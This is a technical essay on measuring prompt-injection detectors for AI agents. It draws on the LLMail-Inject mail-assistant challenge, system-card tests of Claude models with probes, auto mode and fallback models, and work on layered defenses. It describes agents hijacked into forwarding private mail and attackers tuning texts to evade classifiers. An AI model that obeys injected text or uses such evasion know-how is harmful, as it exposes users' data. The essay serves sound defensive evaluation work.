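Developers have tested many detectors mainly on chat prompts, where an attack is a passage of prose. A detector inside an agent also has to process tool names, nested fields and long records of earlier steps. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test from more than 1,000 such records in 12 categories of risk, from prompt injection and privacy leaks to ordinary malfunctions. They tested 13 general language models and 7 specialized ones as detectors. A model's score correlated strongly with its results on tests of reading structured data (0.79, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking) and hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks. The general models consistently beat the specialized ones. Longer records did not make detection worse, and it improved in the later steps, when there was more behavior to judge.

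A correlation across twenty models can't show that the format causes the errors, since models that read structured data well may also be better at many other things. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested the cause directly by having a program rewrite each tool call they took from ToolSafe's collection as a shell command, a line of text that a computer's command interpreter would run. The user's request, the history and the effect of the action stayed the same, so the labels did too. As a control, they added only blank space to the original calls and counted how many verdicts changed.

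On the 1,220 steps taken from AgentDojo, the false positive rates of four of the five specialized detectors rose by 21 to 47 points. TS-Guard's went from 7.8% to 29%. For an agent that takes ten harmless actions, that would raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 56% to 97%, if errors are independent. TS-Guard's recall also rose by 6.6 points, so a tester who looked only at recall would have seen an improvement. Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't change any verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5's false positive rate rose by 2.5 points. The fifth specialized detector, StepGuard, also held steady, so specialized training alone doesn't explain the increase. With only five such detectors, Demirkiran and Ernstberger could not say why StepGuard differed.

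Removing the agent's stated reasoning from the record while keeping the action lowered Claude Sonnet 5's false positive rate by 3.2 points, because the reasoning had been repeating the injected instruction. The same change raised the rate of another detector, AgentDoG, by 11.9 points. A detector's error rates therefore depend on everything the system shows it, and they need to be measured separately for a product that hides the agent's reasoning from its detector.

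A parser of about forty lines can fix the problem with the rewritten calls by turning each shell command back into the original tool call before the detector sees it. This restores the original verdicts exactly. The parser works because a program wrote the commands in one regular style. A coding agent writes its own commands, with loops, variables and scripts that no short parser can turn back into a single tool call, so the tester has to label real commands from the agent's runs.

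## Following each attack from delivery to harm

A tester who has the detector's log and the outcome of each run can combine them in a table with one row per attack. Suppose the stranger's message fails to get private mail out of the account. The agent may never have opened the message, or the detector may have stopped it. Or the agent may have read it and kept summarizing, or tried to forward the mail but mistyped the address. All four runs count as failed attacks, but only the second is evidence that the detector works.

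End-to-end success is the share of attacks that get past all four of these points:

end-to-end success = P(delivered) × P(not stopped | delivered) × P(agent acts | delivered, not stopped) × P(goal achieved | delivered, not stopped, agent acts)

The vertical bar means "given that". The product is exact even when the stages are related, because each probability counts only the attacks that got through the earlier stages. It stops being exact when a tester takes the factors from different groups of attacks, for instance by multiplying a detector's published miss rate by the rate at which an undefended agent obeys. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) similarly warns that, for attacks that pass through several components, evidence that each step can work doesn't show that its probability stays the same when the steps are combined.

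The inbox agent needs a fifth factor because its second detector screens actions and can stop an attack only after the agent has proposed an action. The tester adds P(action not stopped | everything before it) between the factors for the agent's proposal and the goal.

Some tests deliberately measure only one factor. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, counts an attack as successful if the detector labels it harmless, regardless of what the model does next. This is a reasonable way to study a detector, but the resulting "attack success" is only the second factor of the product.

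### What to log at each stage

| Stage | What the tester logs | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The step at which a tool first returned the planted text, if any did | The mail tool returns the stranger's message |
| Not stopped | Each detector's verdict, and what the system did about it | The system passes the message to the agent |
| Agent acts | Every tool call the agent requests after that step | The agent asks to forward mail |
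| Goal achieved | The state of the environment after the run | The outbox holds private mail addressed to the attacker |

Testers can easily mistake an attack that never reached the agent for one the agent resisted. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) planted attacks at five depths in 20 scenarios, from the first tool call to the fifth. The published log-odds imply that attacks succeeded in 12 scenarios at the first call, 4 at the second, 2 at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. Part of this decline occurs because the agent often finishes its task before making a third or fourth call, so it never sees the attack. Dividing successes by delivered attacks at each depth would show whether the agent also resists later attacks better.

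A defense can also affect whether the attack reaches the agent. Wang and colleagues start every attacked run from the first step with the defense on, and insert the attack into the first tool response that contains the passage it is meant to replace. If the agent takes different steps because of the defense, the agent may never request that response. Their software can also replay a recorded run up to the attack and continue from there. Starting from the first step is closer to what a user would experience, but a replay delivers every attack, which isolates the later stages.

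*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) uses replays to estimate how often an agent acts on an attack it has read. The method repeats the recorded tool calls in AgentDojo until the planted text first appears in the agent's context, and checks that the rebuilt input matches the logged one byte for byte. The agent then continues from that point several times, and the estimate for that attack is the share of continuations in which it obeys the planted text. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals, so this also works for agents that run on another company's servers.

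A yes-or-no outcome hides the runs in which the agent acts on the attack but the attack doesn't achieve its goal. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several kinds of attack surface, distinguishes runs in which the agent recognizes and rejects the attack from runs in which it starts to comply but leaves nothing a program can verify. A judging model counted this partial compliance as a successful attack, while a check for verifiable traces did not, and these runs made up most of the disagreements between the two graders. With a stage log, the tester can record that the agent acted and the goal failed, without having to call the run a success or a failure of the defense.

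Four stages are enough to describe an attack that ends with one leaked mailbox, but some attacks go further. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known prompt injection incidents by date and finds that the early ones had two stages, while later ones had up to five. The first demonstration with five stages, in March 2024, was a worm that arrived by e-mail, stayed in the mail database and spread by copying itself. To cover such attacks, a tester has to add rows for whether the planted text persists and whether it reaches other users.

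### Why the detector should not block during measurement

If the system stops the run when the detector raises an alarm, the tester knows that the detector caught the message but can't tell whether the agent would have ignored it anyway. In shadow mode, the run continues after an alarm, so the log can record the detector's verdict and the attack's outcome in the same row. Letting the attack continue harms nobody in a simulation.

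If a detector ends the task at its first alarm, the tester can work out the enforced result from these rows. An attack counts as stopped if the alarm came before the harmful action, and as successful if it achieved its goal with no earlier alarm. If a detector instead deletes a sentence or adds a warning, the tester needs a second set of runs with those changes applied, because shadow mode can't show how the agent behaves after reading the altered text.

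A single shadow run also shows only one thing the agent might have done. With the replay method from *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, the tester can return to the moment of the alarm, let the agent continue ten times with nothing blocked, and estimate how dangerous the caught message was.

When the attacker is adaptive, the tester has to hide some of the shadow results from them. In the real product, a blocked attacker would not learn that the agent had been about to forward the mail. If the test reveals this, the attacker can first find a text that works on the agent and then disguise it from the detector, which is easier than doing both at once.

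Shadow mode can also expose false alarms before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a production agent, built to catch fabricated output rather than attacks. On its first day in shadow mode, the monitor raised an alarm over a legitimately repetitive star-rating field shared by about ten sources. If the monitor had been enforcing its verdicts, the same false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor raised no alarms over the next 26 days. Those 26 days are good evidence about false alarms but little evidence about misses, because a monitor that had stopped working would also have raised no alarms.

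### One recall, three results

Suppose a tester delivers 1,000 attacks to the inbox agent, and 300 of them would succeed without a detector. The detector catches 900, and the system blocks all 900. The detector's recall is 90%, but the end-to-end success rate depends on how many of the 300 working attacks are among the 100 it missed.

| | Detection unrelated to whether an attack works | Missed attacks mostly fail | Missed attacks mostly work |
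|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks among the 900 caught | 270 | 295 | 210 |
| Working attacks among the 100 missed | 30 | 5 | 90 |
| End-to-end success | 3% | 0.5% | 9% |
| Recall on working attacks | 90% | 98.3% | 70% |

The worst of these results is eighteen times the best. With 300 working attacks and 100 misses, anything from 0% to 10% is possible, so neither a recall of 90% nor an undefended success rate of 30% can narrow the range. The last row of the table does determine the result:

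end-to-end success = success rate with no detector × (1 − recall on working attacks)

This is the same product as before, rearranged for attacks that the agent always reads. Recall on working attacks is therefore worth reporting next to ordinary recall, but to compute it, a tester has to let attacks run even after the detector catches them.

Biswas's experiment resembles the first column. Besides ProtectAI-v2, he tested two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The larger one flagged 44% of the 210 attacks. It flagged 40% of those that worked on the seven-billion-parameter model and 47% of those that worked on a smaller model, so its ordinary recall was a fair guide to the protection it would have given.

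An attacker who searches for texts that both evade the detector and persuade the agent shifts the result toward the third column. *VeriGrey* (2026) put a classifier behind every tool call and compared its own guided search with a simpler attacker. The guided search achieved the attacker's goal in 21.6% of cases and the simpler one in 5.2%. *VeriGrey* attributes the difference to texts that the classifier was more likely to label as harmless. The end-to-end rates can't confirm this explanation, because texts that persuade the agent more often would produce the same difference even if the classifier caught both kinds equally often. Counts for each stage would show whether the explanation is right. The classifier also lowered the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack, from 85.0% to 50.4%.

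### LLMail-Inject

The most extensive published record of these stages comes from a public challenge, described in Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024), in which people attacked a simulated mail assistant. A participant sends one e-mail to an imaginary user. The user asks the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of recent messages about a project, and the assistant retrieves e-mails from a simulated mailbox to answer. The participant wins if the defense doesn't catch the participant's e-mail and the assistant makes a particular tool call that the user never requested.

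The organizers combined four retrieval levels, two models (GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-medium) and five defenses to make 40 versions of the task. The retrieval levels differ in how the attacker's e-mail reaches the model. In several of them, the participant had to write a message that the assistant's search would select, so delivery was part of the test.

| Defense | How it works |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the e-mails as data, so that the model can tell them from instructions |
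| PromptShield | A classifier that reads the text |
| Judging model | A language model that decides whether the text contains an attack |
| TaskTracker | Compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the e-mails, to detect a change of task |
| All of them together | The attack has to get past every defense with one message |

The organizers calibrated the detectors to a false positive rate below 5%. The recall figures depend on this limit, since a stricter one would have let more attacks through. The limit is fairly loose for a mail assistant, because false alarms add up over a full inbox.

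*LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts over two phases, using 208,095 distinct prompts. That is an average of 550 attempts per person, but participants could submit attacks through a program as well as by hand, so a few of them may account for a large share of the attempts. About 29,000 prompts triggered the tool, and about 3,000 of these evaded detection.

The study also breaks down about 371,000 attempts, roughly the number made in the first phase, by the stage they reached:

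| Stage | Attempts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 | 97.6% |
| Not detected | 180,000 | 49.7% |
| Assistant called the tool | 7,200 | 4.0% |
| Call was fully correct | 3,000 | 42% |

Multiplying the four shares gives an end-to-end success rate of 0.8% of attempts. *PIDS-Bench* counts any attack that evades the detector as a success, and by that definition the success rate would have been about 50%.

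The steepest drop comes after detection, where the assistant called the tool in only 4% of the undetected attempts. It would be natural to credit the two models with strong resistance, but the record of the detected attempts shows otherwise. The organizers logged what the assistant did with those messages as well, as a tester would in shadow mode:

| | Not detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180,000 | 183,000 |
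| Assistant called the tool | 7,200 (4.0%) | 34,000 (18.6%) |
| Call was fully correct | 3,000 (1.7%) | 21,400 (11.7%) |

Detected attempts triggered the tool more than four times as often as undetected ones and were seven times as likely to produce a fully correct call. The defenses flagged 21,400 of the 24,400 attempts that produced a fully correct call, so recall was 88% on working attacks, compared with about 50% on all retrieved attempts. If detection had been unrelated to whether an attack works, about 12,000 working attacks would have gone undetected, four times the actual number. The second column of the worked example shows the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

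The pooled 50% combines levels with different defenses, so it depends on how many attempts participants made at each level and isn't the recall of any one detector. Spotlighting only marks text, so a level with no other defense couldn't detect attacks. Tested separately, the text classifiers had a recall of 60% to 68%, and a judging model reached 99.4%. Even the judging model's recall doesn't give an end-to-end rate, which could be anywhere from zero, if none of the attacks it missed worked, to 0.6% of delivered attacks, if all of them did. That range is too small to matter much, but the classifiers missed about a third of the attacks or more, so their range is wide enough to change a decision about whether to use them.

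### Why the detected attacks worked more often

A likely explanation is that the features that make an agent follow an injected text also make the text easier to detect. An open order to send an e-mail is easy for the model to follow and for the detector to find, and disguising it makes both harder. When Biswas's automatic rewriter rephrased genuine injections to get past the detectors, the share that succeeded fell from 38.5% to between 15.4% and 19.8%. Similarly, when the attacker in *AutoDojo* received the detector's scores, its texts got past the detector but the agent followed them less often.

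Participants' habits could produce the same pattern without any trade-off. Failed attempts carried no penalty, so participants could send half-finished messages or test how the system responded. A message with hardly any instruction will pass the detector and do nothing. Each one counts as an undetected attempt and lowers the success rate of that group, even though the detector missed no serious attack.

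The mix of levels may also contribute. Suppose participants made most of their undetected attempts at levels where Spotlighting made the model less likely to follow injected instructions, and most of their detected attempts at levels without it. Detected attacks would then succeed more often in the pooled figures even if detection and success were unrelated at every level. A tester could rule this out by comparing detected and undetected attempts within one combination of model, defense and retrieval level.

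TaskTracker could create the relationship more directly, because it looks for signs that the model has changed its task, and an attack that has started to work gives it more to detect than one the model has ignored. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tests this for detectors that read a model's internal activity. It ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, and 800 succeeded against a Qwen model and 569 against a Gemma model. It fixed the detectors' scores before matching them with these outcomes, then measured how well each detector distinguished successful attacks from harmless texts and, separately, how well it distinguished unsuccessful attacks from the same texts. A detector is picking up the agent's compromise if it does much better on the successful attacks, and the presence of an injection if it does equally well on both.

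A detector that responds to compromise may strongly protect the model whose activity it reads, even if its recall on all attacks looks mediocre. But its verdict on a given e-mail could change when the developers replace that model, so they would have to measure the detector again.

The trade-off between disguise and persuasion probably explains part of the sevenfold difference, since Biswas found it after starting from attacks known to be genuine, but the pooled totals don't show how much. Attacks that get past a detector aren't necessarily weak, because *VeriGrey*'s search found texts that passed a classifier and still worked in more than a fifth of cases.

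### Training detectors on successful attacks

Training a detector only on attacks that worked, because those are the ones that cause harm, can leave it weak against some kinds of attack. In LLMail-Inject, the weakness would depend on whether the detector was blocking when the successes were logged. If it was blocking, the log would contain only the 3,000 or so attempts that evaded it. These are useful for closing gaps, but a detector trained on them alone might become worse at catching obvious attacks, which are much more numerous. If the detector was in shadow mode, the log would contain all 24,400 successes, 88% of which the existing defenses already catch. A detector could then score well on similar data without having learned much about the attacks that get through.

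Leaving out failed attacks is also a problem, because an attack that GPT-4o mini ignored may work on a different model, or on the same model with another user request. It seems better to train on both failed and successful attacks and record the outcome as a separate label. The developers can then report recall for all attacks and for successful ones, and give extra weight to the rare texts that both evade detection and succeed.

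*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) kept 256 successful attacks for each agent it studied, at most one for every harmless run. The paper notes that such a set demonstrates what attackers can do but doesn't measure how often they succeed. It also points out that knowing an attack eventually worked doesn't show at which step there was enough evidence for a detector to stop it. A run that ends with a leaked mailbox may contain a dozen normal actions, and labeling all of them as malicious would train the detector to block ordinary work. The paper therefore divides each run into separate actions and labels each one "allow" or "block".

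The harmless examples matter as much as the attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognize when an agent has just read an attack. Probes trained in the standard way caught the attacks but also flagged a median of 80% of matching moments with no injection. They flagged 98% of harmless texts that had the attack's formatting and 90% of ordinary harmless instructions. These figures are for applications the probes had seen in training. The probes had apparently learned to recognize that point in a conversation and the attack's template.

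Adding matched harmless examples to the training data considerably reduced the false alarms. In new applications, though, the probes trained this way missed more attacks, especially those written in plain text without the template. Adding more successful attacks from the same template would not have solved either problem.

A collection that developers use for training is no longer a fair test. The prompts from LLMail-Inject are public, and a detector trained on them may score well on the rest of the collection by recognizing its style. Liu advises checking whether a detector has seen a benchmark's data, or data generated in the same way, before trusting its score. Removing exact duplicates still leaves paraphrases and new attacks from the same templates. Liu also recommends detectors trained on the kind of input they will screen. Two detectors built for untrusted content reaching agents,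 Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, caught more than 70% of injections on each of two agent benchmarks while keeping false positives near zero. However, both missed most of the injections unrelated to the user's task.

### Replays on newer models and the limits of the challenge

The 4.0% and 18.6% tool-call rates come from GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-medium, which are now old models. *LLMail-Inject* therefore replays collected attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. A stage log makes this kind of replay less work, because a classifier that reads only the e-mail gives the same text the same score whichever model follows it. The tester only has to run the agent again and fill in the last two stages. TaskTracker is an exception, because it reads the model's own activity.

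However, a replay is a static test of the new model. The participants wrote their messages for GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-medium, so a low success rate on GPT-5 could mean that the model resists injections or only that it resists messages tuned to older models. The study also includes new attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.2, which are a better way to look for weaknesses that the old messages don't reach. The two kinds of result should not be pooled, because replays measure how well old attacks carry over, while new attacks measure what an attacker can do now.

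The challenge's rates are a limited guide to attacks on a real mailbox, partly because Microsoft had described the defenses to participants in advance. A stranger writing to a commercial assistant would often know less, so the challenge may overstate how easily such a person could evade detection. However, security testers usually assume an informed attacker.

The lack of a penalty for failure probably has a larger effect. The 0.8% success rate is an average that includes many experimental attempts, and a real attacker who sent only the most promising messages could succeed much more often.

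Nearly all of the evidence also comes from one application, a mail assistant with one forbidden tool call. The four stages apply to other agents, but the numbers may be different. A coding agent reads far more text that legitimately contains commands, which makes attacks harder for a detector to distinguish. It can also do harm in many more ways than sending one e-mail.

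## Switching safeguards on and off in the complete system

An operator deciding whether to keep the inbox agent's two detectors needs to know what would happen without them. The most direct way to find out is to run the same scenarios against the same attacker with both detectors off, each one on alone, and both on. In the invented example below, a tester runs 1,000 saved attacks and 1,000 clean tasks in each configuration.

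| Detector for incoming content | Detector for proposed actions | Successful attacks | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 300 | 900 |
| On | Off | 60 | 860 |
| Off | On | 90 | 880 |
| On | On | 18 | 845 |

The content detector prevents 240 successful attacks when it works alone. If the action detector is already on, adding the content detector prevents only 72 more and reduces the number of completed tasks by 35.

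Each safeguard doubles the number of configurations, so testing every combination of five safeguards takes 32. Testing the system with all five off, with all five on, and with each one turned off while the others stay on takes only seven. This shows what each safeguard adds to the complete system. But if two safeguards catch the same attacks, both can look useless, because when either is removed, the other still catches those attacks.

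When testers switch a safeguard on or off, everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the agent's instructions and the attacker's budget. Since the company behind a hosted model may update it at any time, it's safer to mix runs of the different configurations than to finish one configuration before starting the next. Testers should also confirm that each setting took effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 corrects an error by Gray Swan, the security company that ran some of its tests. Gray Swan had labeled some earlier runs "without thinking", but the models had been thinking because a default setting had changed.

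### Replaying old attacks and searching for new ones

The tester also has to decide whether the attacker may respond to the safeguard. In a replay, the tester runs saved attack texts with the safeguard off and on, which shows whether the safeguard would have stopped those attacks. Like other static tests, a replay tends to overstate how well the safeguard works, because nobody chose the texts to get past it.

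In a fresh search, the attacker starts over against the protected system, with the same number of tries and the same kind of feedback as against the unprotected one. The result shows how much harder the safeguard makes the attacker's work. But it is noisier, because the attacker may get luckier in one search than in the other, so the tester needs several searches per configuration.

The two methods can give very different results. In the commissioned test by Trajectory Labs, none of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's safeguards on. The security blogger wunderwuzzi then reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that an attack aimed at that particular system succeeded in 60–80% of a small number of runs. One attack in a small sample can't establish how often attackers would succeed in general, but it shows that the earlier test measured protection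 only against the attacks it included.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's card, dated September 1, 2026, contains some of the most detailed published comparisons of an agent with and without safeguards. Prompt injection probes are detectors that screen tool results. Auto mode combines these probes with a classifier that checks tool calls, as in Anthropic's coding agent. Misuse classifiers screen for requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When one flags a request, an older model answers instead of Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

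In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios. In the computer-use test, the agent works through a graphical interface, as a person would. For the browser test, Anthropic used attacks that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack, and a program checked the outcome.

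| Test | Attempts | Safeguard tested | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Probes | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Probes | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Probes | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
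| Browser, saved attacks | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Auto mode | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

The misuse classifiers stayed on in every run, so even the "without" column shows results for a partly protected system. The results of these tests don't include how many user tasks the agent completed with the probes on and off, so they don't show how much false alarms disrupt the agent's work.

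The computer-use result provides almost no evidence about how well the probes work, because only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, which left the probes almost nothing to prevent. The results for the older Claude Fable 5 are more informative. On the same test, probes lowered the share of attempts that succeeded against it from 2.50% to 1.93%, a much smaller relative reduction than in the coding tests.

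In the browser test, the agent ran in Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on for users, so no user has the configuration without safeguards. Someone who switches on auto mode in Cowork gains only what the tool-call classifier adds to the probes. The test didn't measure that gain because it had no runs with the probes alone.

The choice of attacker affected the success rate even more than the safeguards did. In July 2026, Anthropic had reported that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor in resisting prompt injection. In the September coding tests, with thinking on and the probes off, the first Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, while the stronger one succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic calls the threat model highly permissive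 because a real attacker could not practice on the exact scenarios.

Whether any attacks succeed can depend on the configuration. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The September browser test used a different set of scenarios, and attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of 110 with safeguards off and in none with auto mode on.

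The figures here are best read as an example of the method, not as the current state of Anthropic's products, because newer models have since appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews that model's card, which has its own section on prompt injection.

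Other developers have published less data that allows this kind of comparison. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without showing how success rates change over repeated attempts, and Google's card for Gemini 3 reported improvements over earlier models without absolute rates. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks hijacked a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a third as often with OpenAI's automatic review on than with it off. Microsoft's mail challenge also allows this comparison, because its record includes what the assistant did with detected messages. Participants had aimed those messages at the defended system, so the challenge is not a simple replay of old attacks.

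### Why the same probes look strong or weak

In the first coding test, the probes cut the number of successful attempts by 78%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by only 42%. Against the stronger attacker, the reductions were 77% and 5%. It would therefore be accurate to say that the probes stopped more than three quarters of successful attacks, even though the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

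The large number of attempts explains most of the difference. If attempts in a scenario are independent and each succeeds with the same probability *p*, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^200, by the same rule as for false alarms in a long task.

Suppose the probes remove 78% of successful attacks. In a scenario where *p* was 5%, it falls to 1.1%, and the chance of at least one success falls only from nearly 100% to 89%. In a scenario where *p* was 0.5%, it falls to 0.11%, and the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 20%. The number of broken scenarios therefore drops mainly where successful attacks were already rare. They were not rare for the stronger attacker, since the published rates work out to an average of about 120 successes in each broken scenario without the probes and 28 with them.

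The better measure depends on how an attacker would use the weakness. If the attacker sends one message to each of a thousand inboxes, the attempt rate is more useful because the expected number of victims is proportional to it. The scenario count is more useful when the attacker wants one particular target and can keep trying. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, which would favor the attempt rate, but this protects the target only if somebody is watching for failed attacks.

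Neither measure shows what an attacker could do after practicing against the probes. Anthropic says it trained Shade against earlier Claude models and doesn't mention probes. If the probes were absent, Shade was trained to persuade models but not to avoid detection. The 12.80% would then reflect how well the probes handle attacks that weren't built to evade them, and developing attacks with the probes on could produce a higher rate. Shade also trained on the test scenarios, which has the opposite effect because it makes Shade stronger than an attacker who has never seen them. It is unknown how far these two effects offset each other.

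A fairer test would train two copies of the attacker with the same budget, one with the probes off and one with them on, and then run each copy against both versions of the agent. If the copy trained with the probes on did much better than the other against the protected agent, the present figures would overstate the protection.

### When a safeguard hands the work to another model

The misuse classifiers have a different purpose from the probes, but they had a large effect on the coding results. Anthropic sets these classifiers with what it calls a safety margin: they block some harmless requests close to the boundary so that the company can be more confident they will catch the harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Coding agents often handle commands and security settings that can resemble preparations for a cyberattack, so classifiers with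 a wide margin are likely to block much of their work.

In the first coding test, 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1 came from the fallback model, the older Claude Opus 4.8. Attackers hijacked 9.77% of these fallback requests and none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Under the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were on those requests. This implies that attackers hijacked roughly nine in ten fallback requests, compared with none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. Anthropic attributes almost all of the first test's gap between Fable 5.1 and the more robust models to the fallback.

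Chance alone is unlikely to explain the zeros, since a success rate of 9.77% would have produced about 36 successes in 369 requests. But the classifier did not select requests at random, and those it left for Fable 5.1 to handle may have been easier to resist.

Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 may have answered requests from different scenarios. The totals suggest about one request per attempt, so the 369 requests Fable 5.1 answered would fill fewer than two of the 40 scenarios. The first attacker never broke nine scenarios, and if Fable 5.1 answered mostly in those nine, its perfect record is weak evidence that it resists attacks. This explanation is less convincing for the stronger attacker, which failed to break only two scenarios. Those two could account for only 400 of Fable 5.1's 2,826 direct answers, so it must often have resisted in scenarios where other attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8.

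The attack texts may also have differed within a scenario. The attacker's text can help trigger the classifier, and an explicit order to run a dangerous command may be more likely both to trigger it and to work on the agent. In that case, Fable 5.1 would have received the milder attacks. Similarly, detected messages in the mail challenge were more effective than undetected ones.

The figures for Opus 5 suggest that the attack success rate on the fallback model, Opus 4.8, depends on which requests the classifier sends to it. In the first coding test, the classifier sent 57% of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8, and 2.68% of all attempts succeeded. Even if every success came through the fallback, attackers would have hijacked about 4.7% of those requests, half the rate for requests routed from Fable 5.1. The fallback model and the attacker were the same in both cases, so the choice of requests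 probably explains the difference.

There is evidence for a real effect of routing in the browser test, where the attacks were saved texts. The published percentages give these approximate counts for the runs without safeguards:

| Model that answered | Attempts | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 924 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.8, after a cyber fallback | 121 | 20 | 17% |
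| Opus 5, after a biology fallback | 55 | 1 | 2% |

Some attacks here succeeded against Fable 5.1, but they succeeded about nineteen times as often when Opus 4.8 took over. Testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, which may have made them particularly effective against Opus 4.8. Attacks developed against Fable 5.1 might narrow the gap. On Gray Swan's benchmark of saved competition attacks, by contrast, the success rate was about the same with the fallback (0.06%) as without it (0.07%).

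Earlier results also give some reason for caution. In June 2026, before these tests included fallbacks, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and another Claude model on coding and computer-use safety. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, so the older model did not look much weaker then. Fable 5.1 may have improved since, or the newer attacker may exploit a weakness the June tests missed.

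Routing probably caused a good part of the harm, but proving it would take a test in which the request doesn't determine which model answers. Whenever the classifier fires, the tester could choose at random whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 continues from that point. Both models would then receive the same mix of scenarios and attack texts, and any difference beyond chance would be due to the model. Anthropic could run this test internally, since Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. Outside testers could not easily run it, because Anthropic now requires them to keep the blocking classifiers on.

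A third group of runs could stop the task whenever the classifier fires. Stopping would prevent the hijacking but leave the user's work unfinished, so the comparison would show how much usefulness and how much risk the fallback adds. The existing figures on usefulness have the same selection problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier, so the 5.2-point difference does not measure the fallback's effect on the pass rate.

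### Do two layers fail independently?

An attack has to get past both of auto mode's layers, the probes and the tool-call classifier. Anthropic writes that it "would have to defeat both independently to succeed," but layers that act at different points can still miss the same attacks. The more often this happens, the less protection the second layer adds.

If the layers' errors are independent, their miss rates multiply:

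success rate with both = success rate with neither × miss rate of the first × miss rate of the second

Both miss rates refer to attacks that would work on the unprotected agent. In the inbox example, 30% of attacks succeed without detectors. The content detector misses 20% of these attacks and the action detector misses 30%, so the rule gives 30% × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.8%, which corresponds to the 18 successes in the table.

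If the detectors don't miss attacks independently, the same two miss rates are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 60 successful attacks, assuming that each detector blocks what it flags. If the action detector catches all 60 attacks that the content detector missed, none succeed. If it misses all 60, adding it prevents no additional attacks, even though it looked effective when tested alone.

One common reason the rule fails is that the same scenarios are hard for both detectors. Suppose each detector misses 2% of working attacks in the easy half of the scenarios and 50% in the hard half. Each then misses 26% on average, and multiplying the averages predicts that 6.8% of working attacks get past both. The real share is 12.5%, even though the detectors are independent within each half. Vague user requests could create such a hard group, since in the *AutoDojo* tests they weakened both detectors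 and some restrictions on actions.

The model's own resistance is also a layer, and the September results suggest that it isn't independent of the probes. If it were, the probes would miss about the same share of working attacks whichever model they protected. Under the stronger Shade attacker, the share of successes that remained with the probes on varied widely:

| Model | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share remaining |
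|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1, with thinking | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Fable 5, with thinking | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 40.30% | 37.51% | 93% |

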